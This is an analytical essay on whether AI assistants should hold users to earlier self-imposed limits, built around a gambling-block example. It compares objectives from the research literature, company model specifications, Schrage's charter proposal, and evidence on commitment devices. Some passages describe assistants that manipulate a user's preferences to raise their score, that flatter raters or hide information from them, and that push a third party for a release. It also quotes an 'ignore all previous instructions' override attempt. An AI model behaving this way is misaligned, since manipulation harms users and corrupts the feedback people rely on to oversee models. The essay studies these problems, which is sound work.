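An assistant that serves her initial self keeps the account shut, since 1 is better than −10. But it would do so even if she had never asked, as long as she had been just as calm on Monday and held the same opinions. An assistant that serves her current self opens the account whether or not she made Monday's request, since 5 is better than −1. Both objectives fail the test because the first always enforces the block and the second never does.

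The initial objective also covers much more than the account. Ana asked for one block on one night, but the assistant would apply what she wanted on Monday to Friday's groceries, next month's holiday and everything else. The result also depends on which day counts as the start. If she first set up the assistant during a Friday binge, it would follow the preferences she had while tempted and open the account on calm evenings too.

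Carroll and colleagues give an example of such an assistant in a variant of the cooking game Overcooked. A player prefers delivering finished dishes but would come to like handling onions if she tried it. A robot that optimizes for her initial preferences has a reason to block her way to the onions, even when using them would help the team. Similarly, an assistant that optimizes for Ana's Monday preferences could have a reason to keep her from a friend who might change her mind about gambling.

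The real-time objective is dangerous to Ana in a more familiar way. Suppose the assistant can show her the weekend's betting odds on Thursday, which would leave her tempted on Friday. On Thursday she is calm and scores seeing the odds at −2. On Friday she is tempted and scores having the account open at 5, for a total of 3. If she doesn't see the odds, she stays calm on Friday with the account shut, for a total of 1. The assistant shows her the odds because that gives the higher total.

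An assistant that serves her final self could do better if she is calm again by Saturday and the scoring happens then. But it would also score higher by persuading her on Saturday that the evening had been worth it. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this objective, because raters judge a response after reading it. A model can improve its ratings by flattering raters or hiding information from them.

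Under ParetoUD, the assistant would decline Monday's request. If the assistant does nothing, the account is open on Friday, and blocking the account would lower the tempted self's score from 5 to −1.

Combining the two selves' scores, as Pettigrew's weighted average does, requires a common scale and gives each self a reason to exaggerate. Carroll and colleagues consider what would happen if Bob's present self could give his objection to exposure enough weight to exceed everything the believer might gain. The believer could respond by raising his own score, and neither would ever have a reason to stop. Similarly, Ana could say on Monday that an open account would be worth −1,000 to her, and on Friday that it would be worth 2,000.

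None of the eight objectives refers to requests, but a designer could again store the history in the state. Calm Ana's scores could then depend on whether she had made a request, for example −10 for opening the account against her request and 2 for opening it when she hadn't made one. With those scores, the initial objective would pass the test. As with a reward machine, someone has to put the value of keeping a commitment into the scores.

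Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions evaluate actions and events but can't directly evaluate a change from one reward function to another. Ana may not mind if careful thought leads her to enjoy betting, but she may object if an advertisement does. To express this, she would need preferences about how her preferences change. Harms's similarity factor couldn't make that distinction, because it penalised any change in a person's values.

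### Tests that reward keeping up

More recent work allows preferences to change but mostly gives priority to the newest one. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a game with many rounds in which the person's preference can be different each time. In each round, the assistant sees her action, responds, and earns a reward based only on her preference in that round, as in the real-time objective. The whole sequence of preferences is assumed to be fixed before the game begins. This assumption rules out manipulation, because the assistant can't influence her preferences.

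*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an assistant needs feedback after it acts if people's preferences may switch without warning. Without that feedback, its expected errors grow in proportion to the time it spends working. If it corrects itself after the first error following each switch, its errors grow only with the number of switches. The proof defines the best action as whatever suits the new preference, so each hour that an assistant keeps Ana's account shut counts as an error.

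*PEARL* (2026) models a change of preference by reversing a person's scores, so that what she liked most becomes what she likes least. In one test, her preferences changed over three rounds of training and then stayed fixed. By the tenth round, the method was 3.6 points ahead of a simpler one that always chose what currently looked best.

Other tests use conversation. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), a simulated student changes how she wants to learn at a random turn in a lesson, between the second and the seventh. Although the assistant had trained only on students with fixed preferences, its replies suited the changing students better than the underlying model's did in 56% of comparisons. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) scripts changes across many sessions. Each script records the old and new values of a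 preference and how openly the user signals the change. About a tenth of the simulated users never change, so the test can also detect assistants that infer a change when there was none.

These are useful tests for an assistant that helps with lessons or recommendations. Someone who used to like long explanations and now wants short ones should get short ones. But an old preference followed by a new one can come from a person whose taste has changed or from a person who asked to be held to a limit. If the score depends only on how well the assistant fits the new preference, an assistant that learned to respect Ana's block would lose points for it.

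### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Micah Carroll, who led the paper on changing rewards, think the problem starts with treating preferences as the target. In their view, preferences derive from people's values and reasons, and change through learning, reflection, deliberate effort, drift and adaptation to circumstances.

Preference changes that come from learning or reflection cause the fewest problems. An assistant can aim for what a person would want if she knew more or had thought longer, and this covers the variant in which the landlord has already collected the rent. A real change of values is harder to handle, because the later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that averaging over a person's selves ignores the practical unity that makes them one person.

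They propose that a general assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. It respects her autonomy when a choice is hard and helps her make an informed one. It understands her values, which can take priority over her immediate requests, and lets those values develop without manipulating them.

This fits Ana's case better than any of the eight objectives. A human assistant who had agreed on Monday to look after her bank card would see the agreement as a reason to hesitate on Friday, whatever he believed about her current preferences. A standard for assistants can include that reason directly. However, the standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list conflict on Friday night. Putting her values ahead of her immediate requests favours keeping the account shut, at least if Monday's request expressed her values, but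 respecting her autonomy favours opening it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim their list is definitive, and they think society will have to decide on one.

They also offer a more technical idea that could stop the hybrid of empowerment and commitments from pressing Ana's sister for a release. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that an assistant has an incentive to obtain instructions that are easier to satisfy if its reward depends on its current instructions and it adds up its rewards over time.

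Their remedy is to leave some outcomes unranked. The assistant compares two courses of events only if they contain the same instructions at the same times. It therefore doesn't rank an evening when Ana's sister lifts the block at ten o'clock above or below one when she never does, so it has no reason to nag her. It still prefers to open the account once she has lifted the block. But it also has no reason to ask Ana about the rent, which is the same drawback as ignoring any release that the assistant prompted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into a large system.

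### What each model has to learn

The models that can take account of Monday's request need to know much more about Ana than a present-capacity objective does:

| Model | What the assistant needs |
|---|---|
| Empowerment (2005 formula) | What Ana can do, and which outcomes follow |
| Effective empowerment | The same, and how she and the assistant actually behave |
| Assistance game with fixed preferences | The preferences she might have, how likely each is, and how often she makes mistakes |
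| Evans and colleagues | The same, and how steeply she discounts the future and whether she foresees her own temptation |
| Carroll and colleagues | Every state of mind she might reach, how she would judge events in each, how her states of mind change, and how the assistant affects them |

Several of the eight objectives also require predicting what Ana would have wanted if the assistant had done nothing. That is hard to define for Friday, because she might not have kept a betting account without an assistant to guard it.

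Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already has all this information. They sketch how to obtain it by learning the preferences of many different people and following how those preferences change. This method assumes that people in the same state of mind judge alike and change in the same ways. For Ana, it would mean studying other people who had asked for a block and then wanted it lifted. Her assistant could learn from the results how many of them were glad of the block by Saturday. The designer would still have to decide how much their gladness should count against what Ana says on Friday.

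A present-capacity objective avoids nearly all of this. It doesn't depend on guessing whether Ana is tempted, mistaken or changed, and it doesn't reward the AI for making her easier to please. Those are real advantages for a household robot or a programming assistant that meets a new user. They matter less when the user has already explained what she wants, since recording that Ana asked for a block takes a single entry and no inference about her mind.

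## How do AI assistants let people bind their later selves?

An entry recording Monday's request helps Ana only if the assistant gives it some weight on Friday. For assistants on sale in late 2026, this depends on how their makers want them to handle conflicting instructions, and on whether any setting creates a limit that the user can't immediately remove.

### OpenAI's rule for contradictory messages

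OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source in its October 27, 2025 version. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system messages come next, followed by instructions from developers who build applications on the models, and then users' messages. Guidelines, which context is enough to override, come last. When instructions conflict, the higher level prevails, and within a level a later message supersedes an earlier one.

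Both of Ana's messages are at the user level, so Friday's replaces Monday's. The rule makes no exception for messages meant to govern later ones. The assistant would open the account whether or not she had made Monday's request, so the rule fails the test of comparing the two histories.

OpenAI has revised the text twice since then. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18, and the August 2026 revision dealt with teenagers' relationships with assistants, false premises in users' questions, and honesty about what a model can do. The notes don't mention a change to the order of precedence in either revision.

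Other parts of the Model Spec would slightly delay the model in acting on Friday's message. A model may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, as long as it respects her final decision. If a message conflicts with what the model otherwise believes she intends, it should ask her to confirm before it does anything with serious consequences. The model would probably remind Ana of what she said on Monday and then give her the account. As in Heitzig and Potham's model, asking for confirmation catches slips but doesn't stop a user who has changed her mind.

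Users also have some protection against cancelling a request by accident. When a model can't tell whether a new message changes the subject, OpenAI wants it to assume that the earlier context still applies, taking account of how much time has passed. If Ana asks about the football results on Wednesday, Monday's block should still apply. But ChatGPT shortens conversations that grow too long for the model to process, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. Ana's request from Monday could be lost this way without her noticing.

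A defender of the rule could point out that models must also follow the spirit of an instruction. Suppose someone asks for a quiz and adds, "Don't tell me the answer, even if I beg." A model would be wrong to give in when she begs, because her begging is part of the game she asked for and hardly counts as a new instruction. Ana's request has the same form, but on Friday she sincerely wants the account open, and the spirit of her latest message is as clear as the spirit of her first.

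For tasks that an assistant carries out on its own, OpenAI requires an agreed scope, a record of which tools the assistant may use, how much it may spend and when it must stop. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London and, before booking anything, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. The assistant must then keep to the scope, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's best interest, unless the original user or developer approves a change.

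Ana can widen this scope whenever she likes because she is still the original user on Friday, so it doesn't bind her as a precommitment would. It protects her from an assistant that spends too freely. Every scope must also have a shutdown timer, after which the assistant does nothing more until she confirms a new scope. This is a sensible way to end a permission, but if the assistant has to apply a block on Friday, a timer that runs out on Thursday leaves the account open.

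### Anthropic's preference for judgment

In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell et al., January 21, 2026), Anthropic relies more on judgment than on rules to guide its assistant, Claude. Claude should weigh what a user wants right now, the deeper goal behind it, her unstated standards, her right to decide about her own life, and her long-term wellbeing.

On Friday night these considerations conflict. Ana wants the account open, and how she spends her evening is her own business. Anthropic's example of respecting autonomy is a programmer who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong. Claude can say so, but should then try to fix it the way the programmer asked. But Anthropic also warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment, and it wants Claude to avoid this without being paternalistic.

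The most likely outcome is again a reminder followed by access, but Monday's request could matter more here than under OpenAI's rule. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but if she has said that she wants to improve her skills, that should affect how Claude treats a later request, even if she doesn't repeat it. Ana's request on Monday was more explicit. Holding her to it would also be less paternalistic than refusing a stranger, because she chose the limit herself.

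Relying on Claude's judgment has a drawback for someone who wants to be bound. Ana can't know on Monday what Claude will conclude on Friday, and if a good enough argument can change its conclusion, she has a reason to keep arguing. Anthropic favours clear rules when, among other conditions, "the absence of firm commitments would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". This concern is at least as much about outside manipulators as about tempted users, but the reasoning applies to both.

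### One person in two roles

Both companies let an earlier instruction stand when a later one contradicts it, if the earlier one comes from a higher level. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up an algebra tutor that may give hints but no solutions. When a student writes "Ignore all previous instructions" and demands the full solution to a problem, the tutor should keep giving hints.

The developer and the student can be the same person, though they usually aren't. Anthropic mentions a developer who builds an application on Claude and is its only user, and says that a person's role in the conversation determines how Claude treats her. Anthropic calls the person who sets up an application the operator, and operators can stop users from changing some of Claude's behaviour. So Ana could set up a small application on Monday and write the block into its operator instructions. When she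 types into the chat window on Friday as an ordinary user, the assistant should refuse her.

She could rewrite the instructions on Friday, but that takes longer than typing one message, and the extra few minutes and a different screen might be enough to stop some people. If her sister held the password, she would have to call her sister first. This setup is a workaround for people who can program, and neither company presents it as a way to bind oneself. But it shows that the obstacle isn't technical, because the models can already treat an earlier instruction as firmer than a later one. Their makers have reserved this ability for conflicts between people with different roles.

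### Settings and who can change them

Built-in features mostly let users reverse their earlier choices. In July 2025, OpenAI introduced study mode, which makes ChatGPT ask questions and give hints, and let students turn it on and off during a conversation. A student who chose it in the afternoon could turn it off at midnight, when an essay was due. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, lets users list forbidden commands in a settings file, but they can edit that file at any time. Only an organisation's administrator can install rules that users can't change.

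ChatGPT's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, come closer to what Ana needs because somebody else controls the setting. A parent who has linked accounts with a teenager can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. The teenager can break the link, but the parent then gets a notification, which gives the teenager a social reason not to. In August 2025 OpenAI also said that it was exploring a way for ChatGPT, in severe cases, to reach a contact whom the user had named. That contact would receive a warning but wouldn't control a block.

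The financial stakes of this question are highest when AI agents make payments. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet for adult Pro subscribers in the United States on November 13, 2026, according to *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes. The user saves a card once, and an agent can then find a sweater or a hotel room and prepare the payment. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the seller, items, total and card, and approves the purchase with their face or fingerprint.

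This is a good safeguard against a thief or an agent that buys the wrong thing. But the announcement describes no spending limit that a user could set beforehand, and the biometric check can't supply one. It only confirms that Ana is the person approving the purchase, so it wouldn't stop her from overspending on Friday night.

### What tests of models measure

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents tests that measure how closely they do. A model that scored higher wouldn't necessarily help Ana keep to Monday's request. Under the rule that later messages override earlier ones, the model should open the account on Friday, and holding her to Monday's request would be a mistake.

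Most published research on conflicting instructions concerns instructions with different levels of authority. In *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave models simple formatting rules in a system message and contradicted them in the user's message. The models often failed to follow the system message, which ranks higher. If models are unreliable even in this simple case, Ana's homemade application might not reliably enforce her rules. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

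Other tests check only whether a model remembers an instruction. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, 2025) includes conversations in which a user gives an instruction in the first message and the model must still follow it several messages later. No leading model at the time passed half of the full benchmark, which also covers other skills. But the user never takes the instruction back in these conversations, so a model could pass all of them and still open Ana's account as soon as she asked.

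Yang's experiment with the simulated executive comes closer because he did contradict his earlier position, but he had never asked any model to hold him to it.

A test for Ana's case would need pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the user asked to be bound. It would also need three endings: Ana simply demands access, she reports a new fact that the model can check, or the person she authorized to release her does so. A good assistant would respond differently to each ending. Counting refusals alone would give a high score to a model that refuses everyone.

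### A charter for the agent

*Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, Schrage's August 2026 working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management, proposes changing what the assistant does when a person's present and past selves conflict. Schrage starts from Thomas Schelling's 1978 essay on "egonomics", which treats self-control as a game between a person's present and future selves. He argues that an AI agent is a player in that game. By default, it sides with whichever self typed the latest instruction. An agent can therefore follow instructions perfectly and still serve the wrong self, because a person's selves have different aims.

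Schrage's main example is a chief financial officer who, past midnight before an earnings call, has seventeen recommendations from AI agents in her queue. She approves nearly all of them and goes to bed. The approvals are undoubtedly hers, but Schrage asks whether they came from the self who set the quarter's priorities or from an exhausted one who wanted the queue empty.

The remedy begins with a charter, which is a set of standing instructions that the user writes in advance. It covers what the agent may do, what it should question and when it has to ask. In Schrage's sample charter, the user tells the agent that it "may not treat my latest instruction as automatically superior" to commitments she made deliberately. This reverses OpenAI's rule for its models, under which a later message overrides an earlier one at the same level of authority.

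She also tells the agent that she doesn't want perfect consistency with her past decisions, since she may learn, reconsider and reverse them. The agent's job is to make clear whether she is deliberately revising a decision or drifting away from it. When a request conflicts with a commitment, the agent shows her what she decided earlier, what it now proposes to do, the evidence, and the downsides of going ahead.

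Suppose a user's charter requires her AI agent to flag any supplier contract renewal that raises the price by more than 5%. At eleven at night, she tells it to approve one anyway. The agent logs that the renewal exceeds the threshold and that she has requested an override, then raises the conflict for a decision instead of obeying or refusing.

Schrage doesn't specify how long that decision may take or what happens to the contract in the meantime. The charter lets her earlier self bind her overnight if the agent waits until morning, but it only creates a record and a pause if she can settle the matter herself at one minute past eleven.

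### Holding the work until the request changes

A second mechanism adds a condition to the pause. Schrage calls it reflective escrow, after the practice of leaving money with a third party until the conditions of a sale are met. The agent finishes the work but withholds the result until the person submits a revised request that changes at least one assumption, standard for success, constraint or trade-off. Rewording the same request doesn't count. Schrage would use this only for important conflicts and let most actions go through at once.

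For Ana, the assistant would prepare to open the account and ask what has changed since Monday. If the landlord has already collected the rent, an assumption on the list has changed, and the assistant opens the account once the bank statement confirms it. If she only feels like betting, nothing on the list has changed, and the assistant keeps the account closed. Escrow therefore lets the assistant distinguish the two versions of her Friday without having to guess her motives. It also passes the test, because without Monday's request there would be no conflict and so no reason to hold anything.

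The weak point is the trade-off. A tempted Ana can write that she now values one evening's fun above a small risk to the rent, which is a changed trade-off, and she may believe it. If Holton is right that temptation alters people's judgement, she will often have an explanation ready, and if she doesn't, another chatbot can write one in seconds. Schrage insists that a revision that takes no effort to fake was never a commitment, but he gives no method for telling a real revision from a fluent excuse. He would assign a separate, adversarial agent to argue against the system's own conclusions, since the self that interprets the evidence will favour itself, but this might make the excuses better.

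Escrow probably works best against haste. The financial officer clearing her queue isn't thinking about her standards, though she hasn't decided to abandon them. A question she can't answer with "yes" would make her think about them. It would probably help Ana less on Friday, because she has already been thinking about little else.

### The ledger and the frozen self

Schelling's examples, such as hiding one's cigarettes, left almost no record. Schrage wants commitment devices to also produce data about the people they bind. The system stores what a person committed to, what the agent proposed and what happened, and compares them. "Commitment drift" is the gap between the plan on record and what happened. Another measure is how often the person defers to the agent. An officer who revises one of seventeen recommendations defers about 94% of the time, which could mean that she trusts a well-tuned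 agent or that she has stopped paying attention. Schrage compares these numbers to a heart rate, which a doctor needs to interpret before making a diagnosis.

Unusually, he also counts something as a self only if it can constrain the person's other selves. So the officer has a midnight self because at midnight she can undo what she decided that morning. No self has final authority over the others, so the charter gets its authority from how she wrote it. She wrote it explicitly, after reflection, away from temptation, and with a willingness to let later results count against it. By that standard, Ana's request on Monday has a good claim if she was calm, and a much weaker one if it came from a passing mood.

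Schrage worries that binding can go too far. An agent that serves a snapshot of someone's stated preferences, however accurately, treats them as finished and stops them from "becoming anyone they had not already committed to being". He therefore wants the agent to protect their ability to revise the snapshot. Harms had a similar worry about a first command that could never lose its force.

Schrage wants a ledger that holds a tempted later self to what a clearer-headed earlier self decided, but he also wants every commitment to stay open to revision. It isn't obvious that he can have both, because the aims conflict whenever a revision comes from temptation, and the charter only makes that conflict visible. That may be enough for an officer who will see the log again in the morning, but Ana's rent money may be gone by then.

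The paper reports no trial of its central claim, which Schrage presents as a wager about the next ten years. He says that he borrows the vocabulary of game theory without doing its mathematics. He expects people who let agents bypass their judgement to diverge, on his measures, from people who track and question what they delegate. He predicts that the first group will also report rising satisfaction and productivity, and that both gains will be real, so the usual surveys wouldn't show that he was right. He concedes that many people never wanted to measure one self, let alone several, and that agents that simply do things may win the market.

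Privacy is also a problem, because a record of every Friday on which Ana tried to bet would interest her bank, her employer and the betting company. For workplaces, Schrage proposes that employees write their own charters. The employer may check that a charter exists, that the employee agreed to it and that departures from it are visible, but may not dictate its contents. A manager who can see the departures can still learn a good deal about an employee's private lapses.

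### Savings accounts and smokers' deposits

Economists tested commitments with people's own money long before AI agents existed. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that blocked withdrawals until a date or target sum the client had picked. The account paid no extra interest, so the restriction was its only distinctive feature, yet 202 people (28.4%) opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account, including those who turned it down, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group.

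The bank would release the locked money early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if the client brought documents to prove it. This resembles the rule that would open Ana's account once a bank record showed that the rent had been paid.

In a harsher arrangement, the person who fails loses something. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered Filipino smokers an account into which they paid their own money for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got the money back. If they failed, it went to charity. Only 11% of the smokers offered the account signed up. As a group, those offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the difference remained in a surprise test at twelve months.

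The three-point gain is an average over everyone offered the contract, including the 89% who declined. If the offer had no effect on those who declined, the contract raised the success rate of those who signed by about 27 points (3 divided by 0.11). It evidently worked well for some of the few who wanted it, but about two thirds of those who signed failed the test and lost their deposits.

A larger trial in the United States shows the same trade-off between appeal and strength. Halpern and colleagues (2015) offered 2,538 smokers different incentives to quit. Some could earn about $800 for stopping. Others had to deposit $150, which they would get back with a further $650 if they succeeded. The plain reward was accepted by 90% of those offered it, compared with 13.7% for the deposit scheme. Six months later, 15.7% of the reward groups had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 10.2% of the deposit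 groups and 6% of smokers who got only the usual help. But among people who would have accepted either scheme, the researchers estimated that the quit rate was 13.2 percentage points higher with deposits.

A charter that takes an hour to write would probably have the same problem as the deposit. It might help the people who write one, but most users never would.

### When a commitment does harm

In *When Commitment Fails*, Anett John (2020) studied what happens to people who choose the wrong commitment. She offered low-income savers in the Philippines an account with regular instalments and let them choose the plan and the penalty for missing it. Average savings rose considerably, but 55% of the clients defaulted and paid the penalty. John argues that many people know they have a self-control problem but underestimate it, so they pick a penalty too weak to keep them from defaulting.

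A penalty for Ana could fail in the same way, because it deters only people whose temptation is smaller than the penalty. Suppose unblocking the account on Friday costs her £20, which goes to charity. If betting is worth £15 to her at that moment, she leaves the block in place and pays nothing. If it is worth £50, she pays the £20 and bets anyway, which leaves her worse off than if she had never made the arrangement.

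Gamblers readily accept weak limits that have little effect. Ivanova and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with 4,328 online gamblers in Finland, in which some saw a prompt to set a deposit limit of any size. The prompts didn't reduce how much customers later lost. The number of people who set a limit is therefore a poor measure of success, as is the number of users who switch on a similar feature in an AI assistant.

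Britain also has a much stronger device, a free national scheme called GAMSTOP that lets people exclude themselves from all licensed gambling websites for six months, one year or five years. They can't cancel during that time, and afterwards the exclusion stays until they ask to have it lifted and wait another 24 hours. Ana could have used it, but she wanted to be kept out for one night, and it would have kept her out until at least the spring. An assistant could offer a much more precise limit, but hers controls only one log-in, whereas GAMSTOP covers every licensed site.

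### Directives for a future illness

Some people with bipolar disorder write instructions for their next episode of mania, when they expect to refuse treatment. Ethicists call these self-binding directives, or Ulysses contracts. They go further than other medical directives because they ask doctors to override a refusal that the patient will voice at the time.

The law attaches safeguards to self-binding directives. In the Netherlands, under an act in force since 2020, a person writes the directive with a clinician and describes when treatment should begin. A professional must confirm that she understands what she is signing, and a judge must authorise any compulsory care that follows. In Washington State, people can choose in advance whether they will be able to revoke their directive while they lack capacity. Those who give up that ability can consent in advance to a hospital stay of up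 to 14 days, even if they later object, but a court or two clinicians must first find that they have lost capacity.

Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed 565 people with bipolar disorder in the United Kingdom, and 82% supported self-binding directives. Many described a recognisable change in their thinking when they became unwell. The survey measured the opinions of people who chose to answer it, so it doesn't show how well the directives work.

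The better evidence on outcomes comes from non-binding plans. De Jong and colleagues (2016) combined four randomised trials of advance statements, in which psychiatric patients recorded their wishes for a future crisis but clinicians could depart from them. Compulsory admissions fell by 23%. Part of the benefit may come from patient and clinician discussing the statement as they write it, and an assistant could have a modest version of that discussion with Ana on Monday.

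But these laws offer little support for locking her out. They let an earlier decision prevail only after someone else has established that the later self can't decide, and a tempted adult on a Friday night nearly always can decide. An assistant that refused her on the same grounds would be judging her incapable of deciding from a few text messages, which no court would accept. The assistant needs a different justification, and the stakes are lower than under these laws because nobody is detaining or medicating her.

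### Release, delay, cost and record

The arrangements differ in who can release the person, how long she has to wait, what release costs her and what record it leaves.

| Arrangement | Who can release | Delay | Cost of release | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule for user messages | The user | None | One message | The conversation |
| Limit set as developer or operator | Anyone who can edit it | As long as editing takes | Changing the settings | Depends on the application |
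| Schrage's escrow | The user | Not specified | A changed assumption, standard, constraint or trade-off | A ledger of conflicts and results |
| Locked savings account | The bank, on proof | Until the chosen date or sum | Documents | Bank records |
| Smokers' deposit | Nobody | Six months | The deposit, on failure | A urine test |
| GAMSTOP | Nobody during the chosen period | At least six months | None | A national register |
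| Directive in Washington State | The patient, once she has capacity | Up to 14 days in hospital | A finding of capacity | A signed document |

A delay has an advantage over a penalty for someone who overestimates her self-control. If Ana makes that mistake and has only agreed to wait until Saturday, she loses an evening but doesn't pay a fine on top of her losses. Delay also suits her problem because her temptation comes and goes, while the rent is due on a fixed day. It would work very badly for someone who needs money for a taxi tonight.

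An assistant can delay requests to loosen a restriction while acting immediately on requests to tighten one. British gambling rules already treat deposit limits this way. A customer can lower her limit immediately but has to wait at least 24 hours to raise it. In Ana's case, a request to block would take effect at once, and a request to unblock would take effect the next morning, unless a bank record or her sister allowed it sooner. The delay would apply only to her betting account.

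An ordinary timer can keep the account shut whatever Ana says, so none of this requires a better language model. The assistant would only have to explain on Friday why the timer is running and who can stop it. A separate timer would also protect Ana if the assistant had no record of Monday's conversation or agreed to let her in. But somebody has to control the timer's settings, and if Ana can reset it from the same screen where she asks for access, the block will again last only as long as she wants it to.
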